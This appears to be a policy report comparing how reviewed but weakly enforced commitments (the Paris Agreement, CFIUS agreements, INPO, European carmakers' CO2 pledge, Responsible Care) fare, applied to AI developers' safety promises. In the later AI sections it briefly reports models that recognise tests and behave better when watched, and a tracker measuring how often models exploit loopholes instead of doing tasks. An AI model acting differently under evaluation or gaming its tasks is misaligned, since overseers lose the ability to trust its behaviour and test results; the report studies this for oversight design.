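Three kinds of review take place under the Paris Agreement. Independent technical experts examine each country's reports, including its data on emissions and on progress towards its target. Other governments can then ask the country questions. Every five years, all the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. In the first, in 2023, they concluded that the world was not on track.

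The technical experts can point out missing or inconsistent data, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is adequate. The treaty requires the system to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and to respect national sovereignty. The stocktake addresses adequacy only for the world as a whole, so it does not require any government to defend its own share of the shortfall.

A twelve-member compliance committee can open a case on its own if a country has not submitted a target or a mandatory report. With the country's consent, it can also take up significant and persistent inconsistencies in the country's reports. It can talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan, or publish a finding that the government did not meet an obligation. It cannot impose fines, and its rules bar it from addressing the content of a target.

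These limits make sense for countries that miss a deadline because three officials do all of their climate reporting, but are much less suited to a rich country that chooses not to comply. The committee's role is clearest where compliance is easiest to check, and it has no role in judging whether a target is adequate.

Compliance with even the binding duty to submit has been poor. Only 13 of 195 parties submitted their 2035 targets by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Many others submitted later that year, with a cluster before the annual climate conference in November. The conference, which heads of government attended, seems to have been a better incentive than the legal deadline. The two are hard to separate, though, because without a duty to submit there would have been less to ask governments about at the conference.

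### The opinion of the International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, narrowed the freedom that governments thought they had over their climate targets. It did so in a unanimous answer to the UN General Assembly, which, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, had asked what international law requires states to do about climate change.

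The court held that submitting a target is an obligation of result, so a country that fails to submit one breaches the treaty. Setting the target's content and working towards it are obligations of conduct, under which a country must make a serious effort but does not breach the treaty merely by falling short. The court also held that a government has limited discretion over its target, which must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, become more demanding over time, and be capable of making an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

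The court also found that, apart from the Paris Agreement, customary international law requires all states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The United States therefore still has this duty after withdrawing from the agreement. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct and, if others can prove that it caused them damage, pay reparations.

This changes the classification of the targets less than some campaigners hoped, because the number in a national plan is still not an enforceable limit. But a court could now examine how the government chose the number and whether it tried to reach it. A target chosen without considering the science, or adopted without policies to meet it, is now easier to challenge.

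An advisory opinion doesn't bind anyone by itself, and a state can sue another in the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, because they can give orders to their own governments. In 2019, the Dutch supreme court had already upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The order's binding force came from human rights law and a domestic court, neither of which needed the climate negotiators' agreement.

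### The gap between pledges and policies

The UN Environment Programme compares what countries have promised with what their policies are likely to achieve. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country fully carried out its national plan.

Inadequate pledges therefore contribute more to the problem than broken ones. Governments would avoid roughly 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by keeping their pledges, but would still overshoot the 1.5°C goal by at least 0.8°C. A stricter compliance committee that could enforce the existing targets would leave most of this shortfall, and governments might have promised less if they had expected such enforcement.

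The projections have improved since 2015, when policies then in place pointed to between 3 and 3.5°C of warming. Some of this is due to the agreement, which gave governments a regular occasion to announce policies and investors a rough idea of where those policies were heading. But solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became far cheaper, and many countries would have bought them without a treaty. The latest improvement, from the 3.1°C that the 2024 report projected under existing policies, is also smaller than it looks. The UN agency attributed about 0.1°C of the change to its own methods, and expected the American withdrawal to cancel out another 0.1°C.

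### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Every country in the Paris Agreement is subject to review, so there is no comparison group that made pledges without it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg created one in the laboratory for *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played a game for real money in which contributing cost the individual money but helped the whole group. The players in each group proposed a collective target, pledged individual contributions, and then decided how much to contribute, with nothing forcing them to honour their pledges.

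Some groups played with a review process and others without one. The review let players judge one another, but could not force anyone to contribute more. If shame works as supporters of the Paris Agreement hope, players who expected a review should have contributed more.

Groups with review set higher targets and their members pledged more, but their actual contributions were not significantly different from those of groups without review. Review therefore widened the gap between what members pledged and what they contributed. An observer who saw only the pledges would have concluded that review was working.

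One explanation is that players could look cooperative by pledging a lot without having to spend the money. Players may also have discounted one another's pledges. A higher target would then have given them no more reason to expect the others to pay, and a player who expects the group to fail has little reason to contribute.

The experiment is good evidence that review can change promises without changing behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that this holds for governments. A player who disappoints the group leaves the laboratory and loses little. A government faces the same counterparts for decades, and its voters, courts and opposition parties can use a critical review against it. Governments also pass laws and build power stations to meet their pledges, which makes the pledges harder to abandon later. But the players could see exactly what everyone had contributed. Reviewers of national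 climate plans work with late reports, uncertain data on forests and farming, and targets that countries calculate in different ways, so a government can hide a shortfall more easily than a player could.

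## Mixed arrangements between regulators and industry

Governments have few ways to punish one another for a broken promise. They have far more power over companies that operate within their borders, but they don't always use it to enforce an industry's promises. Regulators and industries have combined promises, outside checks and penalties in very different proportions. Four such arrangements, covering foreign investment in the United States, American nuclear power, European cars and American chemicals, are well enough documented to compare.

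### Foreign investment agreements

A foreign company that wants to buy a sensitive American business usually seeks clearance from CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews such deals for security risks. The president can block a risky deal, so the parties have a strong reason to accept conditions. CFIUS writes these into a national security agreement or a letter of assurance. A company might promise to keep certain data in the United States, separate its computer networks, or get approval before foreign staff visit a site. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that CFIUS must by law consider whether an agreement can be verified and monitored over the long term.

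The government can fine a company for breaking a letter of assurance, although the name suggests a unilateral promise. CFIUS lists a 2023 penalty of $990,000 against a business that twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Without the statement, customers may not have known that a foreign owner might gain access to their data.

Officials from several departments monitor these agreements. GAO reviewed 19 of them, too few to represent the rest. Of these, 16 let the government inspect the company's premises and records, 17 required the company to appoint specific compliance staff, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks whether the company complied during a past period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government. The company hires and pays the auditor or monitor, but officials can reject its nominee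 and comment on the work plan.

The best-known penalty was against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS, the company failed to take proper measures against unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021, and it didn't report some incidents promptly. The committee concluded that this had harmed national security, and T-Mobile paid $60 million. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said they affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests.

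In August 2024, T-Mobile became the first company CFIUS had publicly named when announcing a penalty, a $60 million fine, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024). The breach had ended three years earlier. The fine equaled about seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue at its 2023 rate, so the publicity may have worried other companies more than the fine did.

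A less famous case is closer to the problems of AI developers. CFIUS fined a company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without the security director and board committee that were supposed to oversee its agreement. OpenAI's agreement with California also relies on a committee of directors, but it sets no fine for disabling that committee.

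CFIUS's willingness to punish companies has varied a lot. Before 2023 it had announced only two penalties in nearly 50 years, but it issued four in 2023 alone, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). By its own count, it issued five more in 2024. The maximum penalty rose from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, or in some cases the value of the transaction, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*.

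In 2025 the committee disclosed no penalties, though the law firm Pillsbury cautions in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* that this doesn't mean there were none. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out that site visits fell from 79 to 40. The number of active agreements and conditions fell only from 242 to 234, so officials visited at most about one in six, and companies were less likely to be checked even though their duties hadn't changed. The decline in visits fits the Trump administration's stated intention, described in Covington's *Overview and Key Takeaways from CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025), to move away from complex, continuing agreements.

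It is also hard to know whether the agreements work. CFIUS publishes how many visits it makes and some of the penalties it imposes, but not whether foreign owners have obtained protected data or technology. Many breaches lead to no penalty, and first-time, accidental breaches that do no harm usually bring only a letter. A rise in penalties could therefore reflect more breaches or more attention from officials. GAO found that CFIUS had no documented process for deciding when to act, and officials said this had made it harder to respond to certain violations.

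### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and to inspect them. Every American operator joined and agreed to meet INPO's standards and strive for excellence, a commitment that went beyond their legal duties but was imprecise.

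Nuclear plant operators had good reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, as a powerful force for change.

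An INPO evaluation is a peer review. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch operators, question staff and compare what they find with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant and sends its report to the company's chief executive. Outsiders don't see the report, which should make staff more candid. But INPO has also let chief executives know how their plants compare, so an executive whose plant got a bad grade could expect an uncomfortable meeting with his peers.

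INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but others can act on its findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires its members to belong to INPO and has taken INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. Because the operators would share the cost of a large claim, they have a financial reason to want weak plants to improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, licenses every reactor and can shut one down. Its staff can read INPO's evaluations, and it has relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing more detailed rules.

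The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric, was a test of how much INPO could do alone. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and longstanding problems there, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The group reports that a second INPO study a year later concluded that performance was still declining. The company reorganised its nuclear management at the end of 1986, but on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on the job.

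The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time on at least two occasions. Others had been playing video games. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant changes and replacement electricity. The accompanying $1.25 million fine was the largest in the NRC's history but only about 0.5% of that cost.

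INPO's president, Zack Pate, then called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In early 1988, Philadelphia Electric's president resigned and its chairman retired. INPO had identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not produce enough change until the NRC had cut off the company's income from the plant.

The NRC was not a very dependable enforcer either. GAO found in an earlier report that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years while letting others with similar problems continue. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. If the regulator leaves too much to the industry's own inspectors, it weakens the threat of enforcement that makes companies listen to them.

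American reactors did become much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year; by the early 1990s the figure was below two. Average output rose from under 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. There were also no American reactors outside INPO to use as a comparison.

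Peer review can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant in that time.

### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet, a technical reference site, the 1995 average was 186 grams, so the promise meant a cut of about 25%. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009.

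ACEA's board adopted the promise, which was not a contract, and the European Commission planned to respond with a recommendation and an exchange of letters. The Commission also checked the deal against competition law and found no problem, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. A similar check might help American AI developers, whom plaintiffs have already accused of unlawful coordination. Members of the European Parliament wanted a legal framework for the agreement as soon as possible, according to the Parliament's *Air pollution* (1999), but they didn't get one for almost ten years.

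The associations' voluntary promises were unusually easy to check because every new model already had to pass a standard emissions test, and governments sent the results to the Commission, which published the averages. The associations also accepted a formal midterm review. These are the averages, in grams per kilometre, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010).

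| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Deadline for 140 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (ACEA) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 2008 |
| Japanese (JAMA) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 2009 |
| Korean (KAMA) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 2009 |

ACEA made nearly three-quarters of the promised cut, missing its target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations came within three grams of theirs, but the Commission noted that the financial crisis had changed what people bought in 2009. Several governments were also paying drivers to scrap old cars. Some of the earlier progress probably had little to do with the promise either. The European Commission (2006) thought tax breaks on diesel fuel had probably helped lower average emissions by encouraging people to buy diesel cars.

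The halfway check was falsely reassuring. ACEA's indicative range for 2003 was 165 to 170 grams, and it did better, at 162.5. It then had to cut 4.5 grams a year to reach its target, but cut less than one gram a year over the next three years. The intermediate range had left most of the reductions for the final years. It was also only indicative, so missing it would not have broken ACEA's commitment.

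The target was collective, which made the problem worse. If the average was too high, no single carmaker had broken a commitment. A company that sold large, profitable cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. The association had no power to fine it, and the main sanction was the prospect of legislation.

That prospect became real in February 2007, when the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) set out plans for binding limits. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by a campaign group, argues that the industry's evident failure inspired the law. It also notes that carmakers launched fuel-saving models in 2008 in response to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new taxes on emissions. ACEA's average emissions fell faster after 2007 than before, but because these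 three pressures coincided, it's impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to the coming law.

The 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams for new cars, fully in force from 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. For every car it sold, a manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by four grams would therefore owe €140 million.

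By 2015 the official average was about 120 grams, well below the limit, but this overstates what the binding rules achieved. The 2012 requirement was easy to meet because it covered only the cleanest 65% of each company's cars, and the Commission found that the cleanest 65% of cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams. Carmakers also improved their test results more than their cars' fuel economy on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 40% more in 2015. If so, official emissions fell by nearly 30% between those years, while emissions on the road fell by less than 10%.

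A binding threshold on a published AI test could go the same way, since models already tend to overfit to familiar questions.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The association's members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing nearby residents for emergencies.

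The codes mainly specified what companies had to manage and left them to decide how much to improve. For example, a company had to work on reducing its emissions, but the code required no specific reduction. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could in theory expel a member that made no effort, but by the late 1990s it had not expelled any for that reason.

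Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 1,500 chemical companies, most of them non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and industry would normally emit.

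Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. One possible explanation is that members did less because they could point to the programme, which may have reduced pressure from neighbours and politicians. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

But membership was not random. Large, well-known companies with more pollution were more likely to join, and they might have found it harder to cut emissions whether they joined or not. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which here are facts that help predict whether a plant's owner belonged to the programme but should not otherwise affect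 the plant's pollution. If these facts are well chosen, the variation in membership they predict is almost like random assignment.

One team estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind. Nobody can prove that the statistical instruments used in the estimate were linked to pollution only through membership. But two teams using different methods both found that members did worse, so the programme is unlikely to have reduced pollution much in its first decade.

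The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two-thirds. The companies and the trade association were largely the same, and in both cases members faced no sanctions for most of the period, so these factors cannot explain why accidents fell and pollution didn't. The best explanation is probably that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, whereas most of the harm from legal emissions falls on other people.

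The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification in the early 2000s. Members now have to hire an independent auditor every few years to certify their management systems, and they have to publish figures on their performance. An auditor can find that a company has skipped training or left a known fault uncorrected, which a self-assessment might have concealed. But the certificate covers how a company manages its emissions, so a company with high emissions can still earn one.

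The two pollution studies end before certification could have had much effect, so they don't show whether it helped. Some encouraging evidence comes from ISO 14001, a similar international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) found that American facilities certified under the standard reduced their pollution more than they would have otherwise. But those facilities had chosen certification, while Responsible Care's members had to accept it or leave the association.

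### Which differences mattered

| Arrangement | Precision | Quality of review | Sanction | Number of firms | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment agreements | High; terms written for each deal | Potentially strong, with inspections and approved monitors, but site visits are few | Fines, a new review of the deal, court orders | The parties to one deal; 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 | Breaches and fines known; effect on security unknown |
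| INPO | Moderate; detailed standards, but "excellence" is open-ended | Strong; long visits by experts, with confidential results | Peer pressure and insurance costs, with the NRC's power to shut plants behind them | Every American operator, about 55 at first | Large improvement, shared with stricter regulation |
| European car commitment | High; one number and a date | Strong on averages, but only under test conditions | None beyond the prospect of legislation | About 20 carmakers in three associations | European makers achieved nearly three-quarters of the cut |
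| Responsible Care before certification | Low; practices without targets | Weak; companies assessed themselves | Expulsion in theory, never used | Well over 100 | Pollution worse than at comparable plants; fewer accidents |

The car commitment is good evidence that a precise promise and public monitoring are not enough when keeping the promise is expensive. The target and the yearly results were public, and ACEA still missed the target by a wide margin. Better monitoring would have changed little, because the Commission already knew that progress was too slow.

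Sanctions may explain why self-regulation worked better under INPO than under Responsible Care, but the two industries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show this. INPO was backed by a regulator, the NRC, that could shut a plant, whereas the chemical association never punished anyone. Peach Bottom is evidence that this mattered, because the same company that had failed to respond adequately to two bad reviews changed its leadership after a shutdown. But INPO also had fewer members, they ran similar equipment, and each stood to lose a great deal from another's accident. In the 1980s most also had local monopolies and could often pass the cost of improvements on to their customers. Any of these differences could have made self-regulation work better, with or without the NRC.

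The comparison within the car industry is cleaner, since the companies and the test stayed the same when the voluntary target became law. But the law both added fines and gave each manufacturer its own target. Individual targets without fines might have achieved some of the same effect, because the public could have seen which companies missed them. Oil prices and taxes also changed.

Of the four arrangements, the foreign investment agreements have the strongest formal sanctions but the least evidence of results. They are a useful model for drafting and monitoring a promise, but they can't be used to show that fines make companies behave better.

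### What AI governance has borrowed

The former CFIUS official who criticised the Accord's wording judged it against the committee's agreements. Those agreements address several of the Accord's weaknesses, with terms that an inspector can verify, a government veto over the choice of auditor, and reports that go to officials. But AI regulators lack the committee's leverage, because an American developer generally needs no one's consent to release a model.

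*AI Certification* (2021), by Peter Cihon and colleagues, draws on research on certification and warns that such schemes can fail in two ways. A company may obtain the certificate without changing what it does, or it may meet every requirement without achieving the scheme's purpose. Responsible Care was open to the first failure while companies graded themselves. Since certification began, the second has become the greater worry. Cihon and colleagues also think technical criteria go out of date faster in AI than in older industries, and they suggest relying more on durable requirements, such as training for developers. That would keep a scheme current but bring it closer to certifying management systems, which has the limits seen in the chemical industry.

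Nuclear power is a model for people who want AI developers to take safety as seriously as reactor operators do. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim points to obstacles, including disagreement about which risks to prioritize and a lack of standard safety practices. INPO's reviewers could judge a control room against the best ones elsewhere because engineers broadly agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like. Peer reviewers at an AI laboratory would have much less to compare it with.

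*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, calls self-regulation an important first step but argues that government will have to intervene. It gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and capabilities can spread quickly to other people. None of the four older arrangements faced all three problems. A carmaker knows what its engine emits before selling the car, and the NRC could make Peach Bottom safe for the time being by shutting it down. An order to withdraw a dangerous model comes too late if someone has already copied it.

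Competition is another obstacle to copying INPO. Its members could share their mistakes freely because they seldom competed for customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and a company that told its rivals exactly how its safeguards had failed might also reveal how its newest model worked. Like the reactor operators, AI developers would probably all face stricter rules after a disaster at one of them. But a developer that expects to profit from being first may accept that risk more readily than a utility whose customers could not switch suppliers.

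## Whether reviewed but unenforceable commitments work

A commitment works, as the term is used here, if it makes a company act differently than it would have otherwise. A company can keep a commitment that has no such effect. All the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments publish what their models can do, for example, but a company selling a model would advertise its abilities anyway. A company can also break a commitment that had some effect. European carmakers missed their carbon dioxide target, yet they may have cut emissions more than they would have without one.

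Outsiders can review many of the promises that developers make to governments, but nobody can enforce them. Their defenders rely on reputation and on the legislative threat, which is the prospect that a legislature will impose stricter rules if voluntary measures fail. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. An outsider can check whether the company has kept the promise.
2. The reviewer sees enough of the company's work to find a breach.
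3. The findings reach people whose reaction matters to the company, such as customers, investors, staff or legislators.
4. Keeping the promise costs the company something, but breaking it would cost more.
5. The company cannot escape by rewriting the promise first.

If all five conditions hold, a company that follows its own interests will keep the promise. Because keeping the promise is costly, the company would probably have acted differently without it.

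A commitment might also work when some of the premises fail, because staff may believe in it and an engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to the company's public promise. But a government can't count on this, because the engineer may leave or lose the argument.

### Checking the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check whether AI companies kept a set of promises. It scores all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the original wording of the eight commitments. For instance, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits which staff have access.

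Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but it is the lowest average either way. The figures differ because the results table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero.

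The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous wording in the commitments. For example, a commitment to "protecting children" could refer to what a model generates or to who uses it. If two researchers with a shared rubric often disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise, a journalist or a senator would have little chance of proving that the company had broken it.

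These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what companies actually did. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company could have guarded its weights well, said nothing about it for security reasons, and scored zero. Another could have earned credit for a practice it described on its website but neglected. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

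Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got the points automatically.

More importantly, the study cannot show whether the commitments worked, because it did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing was more an indication of existing good practice than a cause of it.

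In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements in May 2026, after the scoring ended, so they would presumably earn it now. But CAISI has also stopped publishing its results, so the public is less able to see what the sharing achieves.

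Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that vagueness comes from poor drafting. Wang and colleagues recommend specifying the goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, matching each promise to what the company does, and requiring a public report after about six months. The Accord's December timetable follows part of this advice by setting dates, but it does not require a public report.

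### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text of May 2024 is easier to check, at least on the commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The newest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

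| Company | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework by June 2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published; substantially implemented | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published; implementation in progress | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published; implementation in progress | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published; substantially implemented | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Not published | D− |
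| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Published; implementation in progress | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F |

Of the seven signatories in the index, five had published a framework and two had missed the deadline by 16 months. How far each company has implemented its framework is less certain, since Anthropic's status, for example, comes from its own survey response.

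The frameworks from Meta and xAI are probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment has changed what a frontier developer did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them, but Meta and xAI had none. Meta published its first on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit opened. At the time, neither California nor the EU's Code of Practice required or recommended such a document, although the EU had already adopted the AI Act. The promise was precise and had a date, and a company that ignored it would have stood out at a public event.

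The Seoul deadline got xAI to write a framework, but there is little sign that the framework affected a release. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months and took six. The index's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Mistral has not published the safety plan it promised, but it signed the EU's Code in full, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework that outsiders cannot see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. That might affect Mistral's grade, but releasing models openly does not justify withholding the plan.

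### What reviewers can see

A precise commitment is of little use if reviewers check it too late or examine the wrong thing. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it said the testing finished only after some period of broad internal use. Reviewers on that schedule could not have prevented an accident that happened before they finished, and the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

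Models may also behave better when reviewers are watching. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. Recent models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, and Rost argues that access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. He rates six existing arrangements for overseeing AI, from software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and finds that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable. He was the only rater, though, and concedes that the arrangements for the most capable models may simply be the worst designed.

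A better design would help, such as an embedded evaluator who could watch models during ordinary work as well as in tests. OpenAI has begun to allow at least some form of this, according to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter. An earlier issue, *AI #195*, calls the evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

Outsiders can also test a released model without its developer's help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker covering 17 tests, which Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Knowing about differences this large helps customers, who otherwise depend mostly on developers' own figures.

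Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, and nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI, but the model with the best result on cheating was OpenAI's. Similar ties exist across the field. The index found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers.

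### Who hears about a breach

A finding affects a company only if someone acts on it, and companies often control who hears about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. OpenAI told the index's researchers that it had "no written requirement to notify any external body" of serious incidents.

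Published rankings reach more people, but how much they change is unclear. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, citing the response rate of more than half. He is not a neutral judge. xAI had taken part in earlier rounds but stopped answering in the edition that lowered its grade from D to F. A company that expects a bad grade can decline to cooperate, and the index doesn't track whether customers care. Several of the graders are also well known for their worries about advanced AI, so a company can dismiss a poor grade as the opinion of its critics.

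Some evidence from outside AI suggests that rankings can matter without persuading customers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an index that scores internet and telephone companies on users' rights. The study, based on interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. If this also holds for AI, rankings matter because they help people already pressing for change, including those who want a law.

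### What a breach costs

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a regulator and a polluting firm bargaining over how much the firm will clean up, when both know that the legislature may impose a limit if they fail to agree. The firm will accept a deal only if it costs less than the law would, after allowing for the chance that the law never passes. When the threat of legislation is weak, the firm therefore tends to agree to less cleanup. The paper concludes that voluntary agreements could reduce or increase pollution, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on who has more bargaining power.

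Their reasoning extends to a developer that has already made a promise and is deciding whether to keep it. Keeping the promise is the cheaper choice if

C < q × (R + d × L)

where C is the extra cost of keeping it and q is the probability that a breach would come to light. R is the business the company would then lose through damage to its reputation, d is the resulting increase in the probability of a stricter law, and L is what that law would cost the company.

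Suppose a developer has promised four weeks of outside testing before each release but wants to skip it to beat a competitor. The figures here are invented. The delay would cost $40 million. A breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, which would cost the company $30 million in lost business and add five percentage points to the probability of a law that would cost it $600 million. The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $600 million), or $30 million. This is less than the cost of the delay, so the company skips the testing.

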